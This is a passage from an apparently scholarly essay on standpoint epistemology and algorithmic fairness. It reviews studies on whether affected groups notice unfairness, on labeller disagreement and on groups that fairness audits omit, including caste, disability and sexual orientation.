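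The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three replies that are more elaborate. The pragmatic reply is that values help researchers decide what to study and how to classify it, but researchers still rely on evidence to determine what is true. The procedural reply, which Longino favours, is that biased people can correct one another if they have to answer each other's criticisms. The moral realist reply is that some value judgments are true, so relying on them doesn't mislead researchers.

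For fairness specifications, the pragmatic reply works where the parties disagree about facts, such as which debts a credit file omits. It doesn't settle how much worse it is to detain someone needlessly than to release someone who commits a crime. The procedural reply supports including people with many standpoints, but not ranking one above the others. The moral realist reply could support a ranking, but only if people already agreed on which values were true. Bader, who sees no discrimination in a school rule that teachers apply to everyone, would not accept a premise that such a rule is discriminatory.

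The case for an epistemic advantage is stronger for knowing facts than for judging how much weight a court or lender should give them. The two partly overlap, because people need to know what a harm is like before they can weigh it. Walter and Mossner (2026), in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions*, ask whether oppression also brings an affective advantage, meaning one that involves emotion. A claimant whom a welfare office has wrongly accused of fraud knows how that feels, and officials can rely on her account only if they ask her for it.

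### Whether oppression itself gives the advantage

Dror thinks oppressed people tend to know more about their oppression because they usually have more relevant experience and a stronger motive to understand it. Other people could acquire these advantages in other ways. Dror denies that being oppressed gives anyone privileged access in principle, except on some matters that require knowing what the experience is like.

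Tilton worries about people who believe that outsiders can never understand much about a marginalised group's oppression, however hard they try. Tilton calls this the strong epistemic disadvantage thesis. They reason that only members of the group can achieve its standpoint, and that nobody can understand much about the group's oppression without it. Tilton finds support for the thesis in the work of several standpoint theorists. Collins, for example, wrote that the angle of vision arising from Black women's shared experiences was unavailable to others.

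Tilton's counterexample compares two white feminists. In a 1975 book on rape, Susan Brownmiller repeated the myth that Black men are especially likely to be rapists, and Angela Davis later criticised her for it. Gerda Lerner had already attacked the same myth in a 1972 book and explained how it harmed Black women too. Brownmiller's race made her mistake more likely, but Lerner's book shows that the mistake wasn't inevitable.

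Tilton also objects that the thesis gives powerful people an excuse. If a bank's developers could never understand what its applicants go through, they would have no reason to try, nobody could blame them for not knowing, and they could even present their ignorance as humility.

Toole agrees that belonging to a marginalised group is neither necessary nor sufficient for having its standpoint. This makes the theory more believable but also makes it less clear why social position matters. If a developer can learn about informal lending by spending six months in the neighbourhood, a bank might prefer to train its developers that way.

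Cardiff University's *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* suggests one answer, which is that social location can stand in for sources of advantage that an inquirer can't observe. If a bank knows only where two people live, it would do better to ask the one from the immigrant neighbourhood about savings circles. If it then learns that she has always used a bank and that the other person has studied savings circles for ten years, it should probably ask the other person.

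### How a group could gain from being ignored

Standpoint theorists usually attribute marginalised people's epistemic advantage to their experiences. Wu (2023), in *Those Who Know Better*, explores a different explanation, that a group can develop more accurate beliefs because others ignore its evidence.

In Wu's computer model, a community has to find out which of two options works better. Everyone knows that option A succeeds half the time. Option B is either slightly better or slightly worse, and nobody knows which. In fact it is better. Suppose it succeeds 60% of the time, and that people think the only other possibility is 40%. Each round has three steps:

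1. People who think B is probably better try B. The others try A, which tells them nothing new about B.
2. Everyone shares their results.
3. Members of the marginalised group revise their beliefs using everybody's results. Members of the dominant group use only results from their own group.

People revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. If someone is 70% confident that B is better and sees it succeed once, her confidence becomes (0.6 × 0.7)/(0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3), or 78%. If she sees it fail once instead, her confidence drops to 61%.

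To see how ignoring evidence matters, suppose each group has three people who are 70% confident in B and try it once each. The dominant group gets one success and two failures, and the marginalised group gets three failures. The marginalised group counts all six results, so its confidence falls to 32% and it switches to A. The dominant group counts only its own three, so it stays 61% confident and keeps trying B. If the dominant group's next three tries all succeed, the marginalised group's confidence rises to 61% and it returns to B.

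If all six people had listened to one another, they would all have given up on B after the first round, so nobody would have tried it again and discovered the mistake.

A simulation ends when everyone is confident in B, when everyone has given up on it, or when the marginalised group is confident in B and the dominant group has given up. The opposite split can't last, because the marginalised group would keep learning from the dominant group's successes. Wu ran the model 10,000 times for each combination of settings, with communities of 3 to 18 people.

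| | Whose results they use | How often they learn that B is better |
|---|---|---|
| Marginalised group | Everybody's | Most often |
| Community in which nobody ignores anybody | Everybody's | In between |
| Dominant group | Only its own | Least often |

The marginalised group does better than the fully attentive community, except on some very easy problems, which people solve within about three rounds. It also does better than the dominant group when people mostly know members of their own group, even if its members have no more sources of information than anyone else. When the dominant group discounts the marginalised group's results instead of ignoring them, both groups end up with the same beliefs, but the marginalised group reaches the truth faster.

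Wu doesn't recommend ignoring anyone. Ignoring people is unjust to them, and in the main model it makes the whole community learn the truth more slowly and less often.

The model is highly simplified, and Wu presents it as one way an advantage could arise. In Wu and Zollman's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, Kevin Zollman discusses how hard it is to tell when a network model applies to a particular social system. Lending looks like a poor fit because the marginalised group in the model sees all the dominant group's results, whereas a lender collects information about its applicants and shares almost none of its own.

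Wu notes that if a dominant group uses the marginalised group's evidence and withholds its own, the advantage passes to the dominant group. So if Wu's model applies to lending at all, the lender has the advantage. Applicants would have it only if they could see the lender's results and the lender ignored theirs. Publishing the lender's repayment data would bring applicants closer to that position.

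### Where this knowledge could enter machine learning

Fazelpour and De-Arteaga (2021), in *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems*, apply the epistemic advantage thesis to the stages of building a system. The first stage is especially important because the team decides what the system is for and what it should predict. They discuss algorithms that advise students on which courses to take. Human counsellors also encourage students and calm them when they are anxious, which may matter most to students who are the first in their families to attend university. A team that included counsellors and student advocates would be more likely to notice that a prediction can't replace this support.

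Another stage is labelling, when people mark examples for a model to learn from. If the task is to find hate speech in Spanish, a company might give labellers examples in the regional dialects they speak. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga argue that the company may also need more labellers from the groups that hate speech targets, because these labellers may recognise insults that the majority uses without noticing. They add that reading such material all day could harm these labellers more than others.

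The programmer's identity may make little difference once somebody has fixed the target and the measure of success. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga discuss an experiment that found no evidence that female or minority engineers produced less biased predictions, but the engineers worked alone on a task that others had already defined. Research on diverse teams in general has found effects ranging from benefits to slight harm.

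A mixed team may do better because its members differ, even if none of them has an epistemic advantage. Jeong (2024), in *Epistemic Diversity and Epistemic Advantage*, compares diversity and advantage as separate causal theories. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga report that people in homogeneous groups tend to assume that their colleagues know what they know, and hesitate to disagree. Almost any visibly different newcomer might improve such a group. To show that people who had been refused loans knew something special, a bank would have to compare adding them to a team with adding other kinds of outsider.

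The conclusion that a specification written without affected people *will* miss some unfairness is therefore too strong. Researchers sometimes find the problem in the data, as they did with the hospital algorithm, and some developers have done the work that Tilton recommends. It is safer to say that operators who write specifications alone are more likely to miss unfairness.

### Deference and who gets into the room

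Some people conclude that everyone else should defer to marginalised people, which goes well beyond the argument. Táíwò, a Black philosopher, describes a journalist named Helen who offered him a story because she had no idea what it was like to be Black. The story was about a poor, segregated neighbourhood, but he hadn't grown up in that kind of neighbourhood either. He thinks that if he had, he and Helen probably wouldn't have been on the phone together.

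Táíwò argues that people who reach positions of influence have already passed through many filters, such as immigration rules and university admissions. They are often there because of the ways they differ from the people they are supposed to represent. Deferring to them can lead to what he calls elite capture, in which a group's most advantaged members control its political agenda and resources. Shared identity is also little guarantee that someone will protect a group's interests. For example, the emergency manager who oversaw Flint's change of water supply was African American, like many of the residents it poisoned.

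An employer could make this mistake without bad intentions. Suppose the employer in the hiring example asks its west-side staff whether it treats people from the west side fairly. It would not hear from any of the qualified people it rejected.

Tilton and Toole also reject deference as a general rule, but they distinguish two reasons for it. The first is lack of time, which is why most people sensibly defer to climate scientists even though they could in principle check the science themselves. The second is that the truth is inaccessible to the person deferring, and only this would make pure deference necessary. Tilton and Toole deny that knowledge of oppression is inaccessible in this way. They also think people who habitually defer never learn to ask critical questions or look for evidence. They conclude that standpoint epistemology calls for including marginalised people in an inquiry,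 not for adopting their judgments wholesale.

Táíwò would go further and create new settings where people can work together, as Flint's residents did when they brought in scientists to test their water. This requires more of an organisation than inviting one person to a meeting, and it doesn't settle who should have the final say.

### The version that survives

The most defensible version of the thesis is narrower than Hartsock's. People who have lived under a decision system, and have compared their experiences critically, are often more likely than its operators to know what its records leave out and how its mistakes harm people. This advantage shrinks as operators investigate these things. Outsiders can acquire much of the same knowledge, and evidence can show that the affected people are wrong.

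The advantage doesn't help affected people measure disparities unless they can get the data. It also doesn't settle how to weigh one group's losses against another's. A defendant may know better than a judge what a month in jail does to a family, but a crime victim knows things about the harm that crime does.

This version can also be tested, and experiments have begun to examine whether affected people notice unfairness that others miss. If it is right, operators are most likely to go wrong when they choose a target variable and decide which harms to count. An auditor who later checks the error rates would probably not see what the operators had missed.

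## Whether affected people notice unfairness that others miss

Suppose a company asks Maya and Tom to check the same 100 comments for insults, 40 of which are insulting. Maya flags 60 comments, including all 40 insults. Tom flags 30, all of them insults. Maya notices ten insults that Tom misses, but she also flags 20 harmless comments, so she is right about 80 comments and Tom is right about 90.

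Experiments on fairness often show only that groups judge differently. To learn who notices more unfairness, researchers need cases they know to be unfair. To learn who is right more often, they also have to count how often each group sees unfairness where there is none. Testing the epistemic advantage thesis, which holds that marginalised groups' standpoints give better knowledge of some matters, requires evidence about who is right.

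### How Black and white Americans judge discrimination

Psychologists ran four studies of how Black and white Americans weigh intent and harm when they judge discrimination. The first examined 36 opinion columns about the 2009 arrest of Henry Louis Gates, a Black Harvard professor. A neighbour had reported a possible burglary when Gates couldn't get into his own house, and a white police officer arrested him after an argument. Two students who didn't know the columnists' race rated each column. White columnists were more likely than Black ones to deny that race had motivated the officer, and to blame Gates. Black columnists wrote more than white ones about the harm racism does to Black people in general, but no more about the harm to Gates.

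In the second study, 224 people read an invented news story about a cashier who detained a Black 17-year-old on suspicion of shoplifting. The boy had stolen nothing, but his football team suspended him under a rule about trouble with the police. The story came in four versions, which varied how clearly the cashier had acted on race and how much football the boy missed. Participants then rated the event as discrimination on a scale from 0 to 8. Clear racial intent raised the average rating from 5.2 to 6.3. The length of the suspension affected the two groups differently:

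| | Suspended for a quarter of one game | Suspended for three games |
|---|---|---|
| Black participants | 5.98 | 6.65 |
| White participants | 5.38 | 4.98 |

The difference between the two groups' changes was statistically significant, though neither change was significant by itself. Swim, Scott and colleagues (2003), in *The Role of Intent and Harm in Judgments of Prejudice and Discrimination*, found something similar in four earlier experiments, where harm affected targets' judgments more than observers'.

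It isn't obvious which group was right about the football player. The cashier didn't choose the length of the suspension, so the length is irrelevant from Freeman's perpetrator perspective but relevant from his victim perspective. The two groups used the same facts differently, and the experiment had no standard for judging which use was correct.

The last two studies used a lawsuit over an employment test. Black people made up 20% of the applicants but only 4% of the new hires, and an analyst had found several questions culturally biased and irrelevant to the job. Some participants spent four minutes writing about what they would think and feel in the rejected applicant's place, while others wrote about the details of the case. Among 147 white students, taking the applicant's perspective raised ratings of both intent and harm. In the final study, of 198 people, it also made white participants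 more likely to see discrimination, but hardly changed Black participants' views on that. The psychologists suggest that Black participants were already taking the victim's perspective.

If four minutes of writing can narrow the gap, white participants were at least able to see the case differently, as Tilton would expect. But nobody asked participants to imagine being the employer, so the exercise may have helped them understand what was wrong with the test, or it may only have led them to side with the man they had been thinking about.

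People within a racial group also disagree about what is racist. *Is psychology getting race wrong?* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which Joel Martinez asked Black, Latino and white Americans how racist they found a series of anti-immigrant tweets. White participants gave lower ratings on average in two samples, of 306 and 301 people. Yet people within each racial group disagreed with one another as much as people across the whole sample did. An organisation that consults one Black employee about racism therefore learns little about what another Black employee would say.

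### What majority votes do to minority judgments

Developers train many AI systems on people's labels, so these disagreements affect the systems. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. LGBTQ+ people and young adults, who have historically faced a higher risk of harassment, were more likely to call a random comment toxic, as were people who had experienced harassment.

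Developers often ask several people to label each comment and keep the majority's answer. Suppose one labeller in ten belongs to a minority, and only its members recognise a certain insult. If three randomly chosen labellers read each comment, a majority will recognise the insult only when at least two of them belong to the minority, which happens 2.8% of the time. Extra labellers usually make a majority vote more reliable, but here five do worse than three, because at least three of the five must belong to the minority, and the chance of that is below 1%.

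In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher call this problem perspectival homogenisation. It occurs when some part of a system's development unjustifiably excludes relevant disagreement or weakens its influence. A majority vote excludes the minority's answer. Averaging the labels only weakens it, but the result may be no better. The insult in the example would score about 10% on average, so a filter with a cutoff of 50% would still let it through. Fazelpour and Fleisher cite systems that wrongly label African American English as toxic, and others that fail to recognise homophobic posts as hate speech. They recommend addressing the problem during label collection, because the people who collect the labels often have no control over the finished model.

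The calculation assumes that the minority labellers are right. If they had misread the comment, outvoting them would improve the result, so the definition covers only relevant disagreement. Because group membership alone doesn't give anyone a standpoint, a company that recruits labellers only by race or gender may not gain the knowledge it was missing.

Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), in *Label from Somewhere*, tried to get labellers to do some of the reflection that standpoint theorists recommend. They asked 30 online workers to rate how fair short texts were, say which parts of their background seemed relevant, mark the words that had influenced them and explain the connection. They later interviewed five of them. The exercise led some people to recognise the limits of what they knew or to reconsider their views, but it could also be emotionally demanding. It took workers 32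 minutes on average, with only two rounds of rating.

The study was qualitative, so it can't show whether reflection makes labels more accurate. The workers also reflected alone, not as a group.

### Raters inside and outside the targeted group

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, compared insiders and outsiders more directly. In January 2024, 225 people red teamed a language model in 8,360 conversations, meaning they tried to provoke it into breaking its rules. In some conversations, they tried to make it produce hate speech or stereotypes about a particular race, gender or combination of the two. Other people, some from the targeted group and some not, then rated whether it had done so.

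| Rule | Insiders' ratings that the model broke the rule | Outsiders' ratings that it did |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% |
| Both rules together | 45% | 39% |

The difference was statistically significant for hate speech but not for stereotypes. (In their text, Weidinger and colleagues give the outsiders' combined rate as 30%, but their table has 39%, which fits the separate figures better.)

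The raters' written explanations suggest that insiders and outsiders also noticed different things. Insiders more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders more often objected when the model let a user's offensive remark pass. Outsiders also more readily excused a conversation because the model had refused a request or added a disclaimer. These observations are less certain than the percentages because they come from a sample of conversations that the researchers read themselves.

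Raters from both sides judged only 17% of the conversations, so part of the gap between the percentages could come from differences between the conversations.

A higher rate doesn't mean the insiders are right, either. They could be like Maya, who caught every insult but raised 20 false alarms. Weidinger and colleagues had no independent list of which replies were hateful. They assumed from the start that belonging to a group gives people expertise about insults to it. When two raters disagreed strongly, the researchers asked for a third opinion, normally from another insider.

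That assumption is more reasonable for insults than for most questions about fairness. Whether a remark insults a group depends partly on how its members take it, so their reaction is part of the evidence, whereas a lender's false negative rate doesn't depend on anyone's reaction.

Insiders' success rate in making the model fail wasn't significantly different from outsiders'. The researchers had expected people to know the usual insults against their own group, and had assigned them half of the attacks on that group.

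### Audits by ordinary users

Whereas the STAR researchers decided which rules people should test, Lam, Gordon and colleagues let people choose what to look for (*End-User Audits*, 2022). They built a tool called IndieLabel and used it to examine Perspective API, software that publishers use to detect toxic comments.

Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) describes how IndieLabel works. A user rates about 20 comments, and the tool predicts how that person would rate a much larger set. It then shows where Perspective's ratings differ from those predictions. The user can explore the differences by topic and write a report for the developers, all in about half an hour.

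Seventeen people without technical training found problems in the toxicity classifier Perspective. Experts had already documented some of these, but others had received less attention, such as Perspective missing veiled forms of hate and flagging slurs that marginalised communities had reclaimed.

Experts can find some of these problems too. The Stanford Daily's *‘People will always disagree’* describes a test by researchers from the Alan Turing Institute and Oxford in which Perspective and three other systems struggled with reclaimed slurs. If ordinary users have an advantage, it may be that they think to ask about such problems.

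Lam and colleagues didn't give IndieLabel to experts or to people from unaffected groups, so nobody knows whether those people would have found as much. IndieLabel also uses each person's own opinions as the standard, so any disagreement with Perspective counts as a possible error. This is a good way to collect complaints, but it can't show which are correct. The participants sometimes contradicted one another. Some objected to a slur against people with intellectual disabilities only when a commenter used it as an insult, while others objected to any use.

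Users may also find faults simply because so many people use a system. Twitter's own tests missed a racial bias in its photo-cropping tool, which users exposed by trying it in ways the developers hadn't anticipated. Later tools help people pool such discoveries. *WeAudit* (2025) presents a system for auditing generative AI alone or in a group, along with a three-week trial and interviews with industry workers. The trial suggests that such tools can help users describe problems in a form developers can act on.

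### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can address the lack of a correct answer by introducing a fault deliberately. Chen, Jang and Sundar (2025), in *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, did this in three experiments with 769 people. Participants saw a prototype emotion-recognition system and examples of its training photographs. In one version, all the happy faces were white and all the unhappy faces were Black, so a system could learn to treat race as a sign of emotion.

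Most participants didn't notice. They judged the system by its performance instead, and became suspicious when it misread Black people's expressions but not white people's.

Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes a third experiment, which had equal numbers of Black and white participants. Black participants were more likely to identify the bias, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black. Their advantage mostly disappeared when the happy faces were Black and the unhappy ones white, although a system could learn a false link between race and emotion just as easily from those photographs.

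This is the best evidence here that members of an affected group notice a fault that others miss. It also suggests that they notice the fault because it reflects badly on them, not because they are better at detecting bias in general. If so, a lender that consulted only one disadvantaged group could still miss faults that harm another.

Nelson, Adams and Salter (2013), in *The Marley Hypothesis*, tested Black and white American students' knowledge of past racism with a list of statements, some true and some invented but plausible. There were 74 Black and 199 white students, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Claims of “Post-Racial” Society and Other Denials of Racism May Reflect Ignorance*. Because some statements were false, a student couldn't score well just by being ready to believe in racism. The Black students were better at telling fact from fiction, which partly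 explained why they perceived more racism in the present.

The white students attended a university in the Midwest and the Black students attended two historically Black universities, so the gap might reflect what those universities teach. *Ignoring History, Denying Racism* (Bonam, Nair Das and colleagues, 2018) later reported a gap between Black and white students at the same university. But *Ignorance of History and Perceptions of Racism* (Strickhouser and colleagues, 2018) reported two replications elsewhere, which found a much smaller difference that wasn't statistically significant.

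Even if the gap is real, anyone can learn history from a book, which fits Dror's view that outsiders can acquire such knowledge too.

### How self-interest affects judgments of fairness

People affected by a system also have a stake in its decisions. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied 579 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The researchers told them about an algorithm that decided who would get a qualification for better-paid work. Each worker saw a table of the algorithm's error rates, which were either nearly equal across groups or very unequal, such as 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women. The worker then received a pass or a fail, which the researchers had in fact assigned at random.

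Workers rated the algorithm's fairness on a seven-point scale. Failing lowered the rating by 1.03 points, while seeing unequal error rates lowered it by only 0.40. The researchers had predicted that young people, white people and men would find the algorithm fairer than others, but age, race and gender had no significant overall effect.

Some of the workers' reaction to failing may have been reasonable. A worker who knows she does good work, and then fails, has some evidence that the algorithm makes mistakes. But workers who had expected to fail also thought the algorithm was less fair when they failed, which looks more like self-interest because the algorithm had agreed with their own prediction.

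The result is sometimes a reason to distrust complaints, but it applies equally to satisfied people. Borrowers who got loans would probably overrate a lender's fairness, and the lender might too, because it profits from the system.

Having no stake doesn't guarantee good judgment either. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people, recruited largely through university and data science networks, about an imaginary system for detecting cancer. When participants had no information about how well a model could do for each race, they preferred equal accuracy. But if they learned that models trained on each race separately were right 88% and 78% of the time, they tended to think it fairer for the final system to keep the difference.

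One alternative system was right 88% of the time for both races. It would have helped one group of patients without making the other worse off. Participants may have thought it unrealistic, but a patient in the group with 78% accuracy would have had an obvious reason to prefer it.

### When people disagree about the criteria

In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) asked 1,193 people in the United States about algorithms that recommend who should get a job interview or be released on bail. Participants read about an algorithm that treated all groups alike, one that favoured historically privileged groups, or an "affirmative" one that favoured historically marginalised groups.

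Participants generally approved of equal treatment and disapproved of favouring the privileged, whatever their politics or race. They disagreed about the affirmative algorithm. In hiring, liberals trusted and supported it more than conservatives did, and the effect of race wasn't significant. In bail decisions, non-white participants rated it more highly than white participants did, and the effect of politics wasn't significant.

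Participants also disagreed about who was marginalised. In the bail experiment, white participants were less likely to mention racial minorities. But telling people about historical injustice had no significant effect on their ratings. Lima and colleagues report in *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice* (2025) that explaining how algorithms learn from past human decisions did not change people's views either.

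Non-white participants might support affirmative bail algorithms because they know more about the courts, have different values or expect to benefit. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and only the first would be an epistemic advantage.

In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) had 26 people without AI expertise make most of the choices in a fairness specification. Using German credit data, each person chose which characteristics to compare, which fairness measure to use for each one and the largest gap they would accept. They considered many characteristics that the law doesn't protect and used different measures for different characteristics. Some preferred to design their own measures. They also set stricter tolerances than experts usually do. Common standards include the four-fifths ratio and a gap of ten percentage points.

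No experts did the same task for comparison, and the participants were potential borrowers rather than people a lender had refused. They also didn't have to keep a bank solvent, a responsibility that might have made them more tolerant of gaps. But the study suggests that a specification written from a borrower's position would differ from the usual one in the groups it compares, the measures it uses and the gaps it tolerates.

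### Which study supports which claim

The table covers the studies that bear most directly on differences between groups.

| Study | Do groups judge differently? | Do they notice different things? | Is one group right more often? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four studies of intent and harm | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |
| Martinez, described by Dolan | Yes, but people within each group disagree as much | Not tested | Not tested |
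| Kumar and colleagues | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |
| Weidinger and colleagues | Yes, about hate speech | Their explanations suggest so | Not tested |
| Lam and colleagues | Individual users do | Possibly, but there was no comparison group | Not tested |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | Yes, mainly when their own group looks bad | Only about that planted fault |
| Nelson and colleagues | Yes | Not tested | Yes, about history, but replications conflict |
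| Wang and colleagues | Not overall by race, age or gender | Not tested | Not tested |
| Lima and colleagues | Yes, about affirmative algorithms | Not tested | Not tested |

None of these studies examined people whom a real lender or court had turned down. In a better test, researchers would plant known faults in a lending system, such as a credit file that leaves out savings circles, and ask refused applicants, successful applicants and loan officers to look for them. They would then count the faults each group found and its false alarms. If half of the refused applicants first met to compare their experiences, the experiment could also test whether working out a standpoint together adds anything to what people already know from their position.

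## Which groups fairness specifications leave out

A fairness specification that compares groups can only reveal disparities between groups that its author chose to compare. Experiments have a similar problem, because they depend on whom the researchers thought to recruit.

Researchers study some groups far more often than others. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) reviews 189 papers on bias in AI systems that four leading conferences and organisations published over ten years. Many of them cover more than one kind of bias.

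| Kind of bias | Papers, out of 189 |
|---|---|
| Gender | 151 |
| Race or ethnicity | 57 |
| Age | 39 |
| Religion | 36 |
| Nationality | 25 |

Of the 151 papers on gender, 138 considered only men and women. Researchers often said they studied gender because labelled data were easy to get. Ghosh and Wilson found only a few papers on other groups, such as oppressed castes, people who stutter and speakers of lesser-known dialects.

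In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) examined 36 datasets that researchers use to test decision systems such as those in lending and bail. None of the datasets recorded religion. Three recorded disability, but no researcher had used that information. Most of the papers they studied date from 2021 or earlier, but they found similar practices in papers from 2023.

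### Groups the law does not list

Authors often take their list of groups from the law. Simson and colleagues compared six international human rights documents with US lending law and EU hiring law. Five of the six documents prohibit discrimination based on social origin and on wealth. The US and EU laws include neither, although US lending law protects people who receive public assistance.

One reason researchers neglect class, according to Simson and colleagues, is that people tend to think the rich and the poor deserve what they have. Another is that many models already use income, either as the target variable or as a predictor. A lender can compare approval rates for men and women without questioning how it makes money, but if it compared rates for rich and poor applicants, it would have to ask whether income should decide who gets a loan.

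Caste is a hereditary ranking of social groups, historically important in South Asia, with people known as Dalits at the bottom. India has prohibited caste discrimination since 1948, according to a Fortune (2023) report on Seattle's decision to do the same. Seattle's was the first discrimination law in the United States to name caste explicitly, according to the National Law Review. People who complained of caste discrimination had to call it discrimination by race, religion, ancestry or national origin. California's governor vetoed a statewide caste bill later that year, and LAist reports that he thought it unnecessary because those categories already covered caste.

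An auditor who compares applicants only by national origin won't find caste discrimination within a national-origin group. Suppose an employer hires 40% of all its applicants, including 40 of the 100 who are Indian. Of those 100, 75 come from dominant castes and 25 are Dalits. If the employer hires 36 of the dominant-caste applicants (48%) and 4 of the Dalits (16%), the audit will miss the gap because the rate for Indians as a whole is the same as the overall rate.

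Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021), in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who work with marginalised Indian communities. They concluded that methods designed for the United States often don't suit India. For example, a surname can indicate someone's caste, but a postcode may indicate little about them because slums and expensive houses often share one. Indians may also start from a different idea of fairness. Nearly every interviewee mentioned reservations, the quotas that India's constitution allows for marginalised groups. A specification based on quotas would use a fixed share of places as its baseline and wouldn't need to compare error rates.

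Recent tests of language models suggest that neglecting caste matters. In *ImplicitBBQ*, Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models short stories about two people, with hints about who they were. A story might mention that one person wears a janeu, a thread associated with Brahmins, a high caste. The researchers then asked questions such as which person was the criminal. When the story didn't say, the right answer was "unknown".

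The bias score is the share of answers that fit a stereotype minus the share that go against it, so a model that gave 70 stereotypical answers and 10 opposite ones to 100 questions would score 0.60. Among the eight models with publicly downloadable weights, the average score was 0.60 for caste, 0.43 for socioeconomic status, 0.30 for age, 0.15 for region and 0.11 for religion. Vedula and colleagues report that gender had the least bias. When they added instructions to be fair and five worked examples, the score for socioeconomic status fell to 0.04, but the score for caste fell only to 0.23.

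The test can't show whether models do best on gender because researchers have worked on it most, since some hints may be stronger than others. It also covered only 11 models, none of which was its maker's strongest. Another benchmark for India, *IndiCASA* (2025), found similar levels of bias for caste and socioeconomic status, so the ranking may depend on the test.

Telling a model to ignore caste may not work. In *Sima AIunty* (2026), caste still affected how models judged possible marriages after the researchers told the models to disregard it. However, the researchers had also asked the models to judge as someone from a traditional family would, so the models may partly have been playing that role.

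### Attributes nobody records

A law can list an attribute that employers don't record. In October 2026, the Madras High Court ruled that private employers and private schools in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu can't require applicants to state their caste (Singh, 2026, *Private Employers, Educational Institutions Can't Mandatorily Seek Caste Details In Application Forms*). An employer that doesn't know which applicants are Dalits will find it harder to discriminate against them on purpose, but also harder to check whether its software discriminates against them.

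Tomasev, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics*, discuss why data on sexual orientation and gender identity may be missing. Sometimes the people who collect data don't think to ask. In other cases privacy law forbids the question, or an honest answer could put someone in danger. Both characteristics can also change over time and mean different things in different societies, so the fixed options on a form may not describe them accurately.

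Researchers don't always notice that a dataset is missing an attribute. Simson and colleagues found that 10 of 22 publications using a popular German credit dataset reported the borrowers' sex, although the dataset doesn't contain enough information to determine it.

An auditor could ask people to volunteer the information, but those who do may not be typical. Suppose a bank has two branches, each with 50 creditworthy gay applicants. At the first branch, 40 of them say that they are gay, and the bank rejects 10% of gay applicants whether or not they say so. At the second, only 10 say so, and the bank rejects 30%. The auditor would count 7 rejections among the 50 people who disclosed, or 14%. The true rate is 20 out of 100, or 20%. The auditor's estimate is too low because fewer people disclosed at the branch that rejected more gay applicants.

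Guessing people's sexual orientation from other data can put them in danger. In 2017, researchers at Stanford trained a model to predict it from 35,326 photographs of faces. Critics found serious flaws in the study, but Tomasev and colleagues expect that systems using people's online behaviour could become accurate. An accurate system would be more dangerous than a flawed one in a country where homosexuality is a crime.

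Auditors can test a system without knowing anything about real people's identities. Tomasev and colleagues cite an experiment in which people gave the same CVs lower scores with items associated with being queer than without them. An auditor could send these pairs of CVs to hiring software. This only works if there is a cue that people recognise. Vedula and colleagues had to leave race out of their benchmark because their annotators couldn't agree on any cue for it. The benchmark also leaves out non-binary people.

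Another approach is to train a model to protect groups without knowing who belongs to them. If a developer wants to protect any group that makes up at least a tenth of applicants, she can limit the average error for the tenth of applicants on whom the model does worst. No group of that size or larger can then have an average error above the limit. However, that tenth may mostly be people whose behaviour is hard to predict for reasons unrelated to discrimination.

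### Groups too small or too varied to measure

Suppose an employer uses software to score video interviews, and 40 of its qualified applicants are disabled. The software wrongly rejects 12 of them, or 30%. To see how much this figure could owe to chance, an auditor can calculate an approximate 95% confidence interval, where p is the error rate and n is the number of people:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70/40) = 0.30 ± 0.14

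The long-run error rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 44%. If the software rejects 20% of 4,000 other qualified applicants, the difference between the two groups isn't statistically significant. An auditor who reports only significant differences would leave out disabled applicants, even though the software rejected them 1.5 times as often as the others. To reduce the margin of error to five percentage points, the employer would need data on about 320 qualified disabled applicants.

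Disability also covers people with very different needs. Perhaps 8 of the 40 applicants have a speech impairment, and the software rejects 7 of them but only 5 of the other 32, or 16%. The overall rejection rate of 30% describes neither group well. Dividing the sample makes both groups smaller, but it makes the problem obvious. If the software normally rejected 20% of qualified people, the chance that it would reject at least 7 out of 8 is less than one in ten thousand. This calculation assumes that the auditor chose to examine speech impairments beforehand. If she tried dozens of ways to divide the 40 people, she would be more likely to find a striking result by chance.

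A fault can also be clear without statistics. One interview is enough to show that software can't transcribe a person who stutters, though it won't show how many people are affected. Testing language models for disability bias doesn't require a sample of disabled people either, and *IndiCASA* found consistently high levels of this bias across the models it tested.

Simson and colleagues think researchers avoid disability partly because it is so varied, and partly because collecting the data raises ethical problems and US employers are limited in what they may ask. They would like researchers to keep small groups in their analyses and report how uncertain the results are, but researchers usually remove these groups. Of 59 publications that used the COMPAS data and explained how they handled race, 38 deleted some defendants and 20 merged racial groups. Only one kept all six original categories,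 and no other publication kept Asian and Native American defendants as separate groups. Much of what researchers have learned from this dataset therefore concerns only two groups of defendants.

### Combinations of attributes

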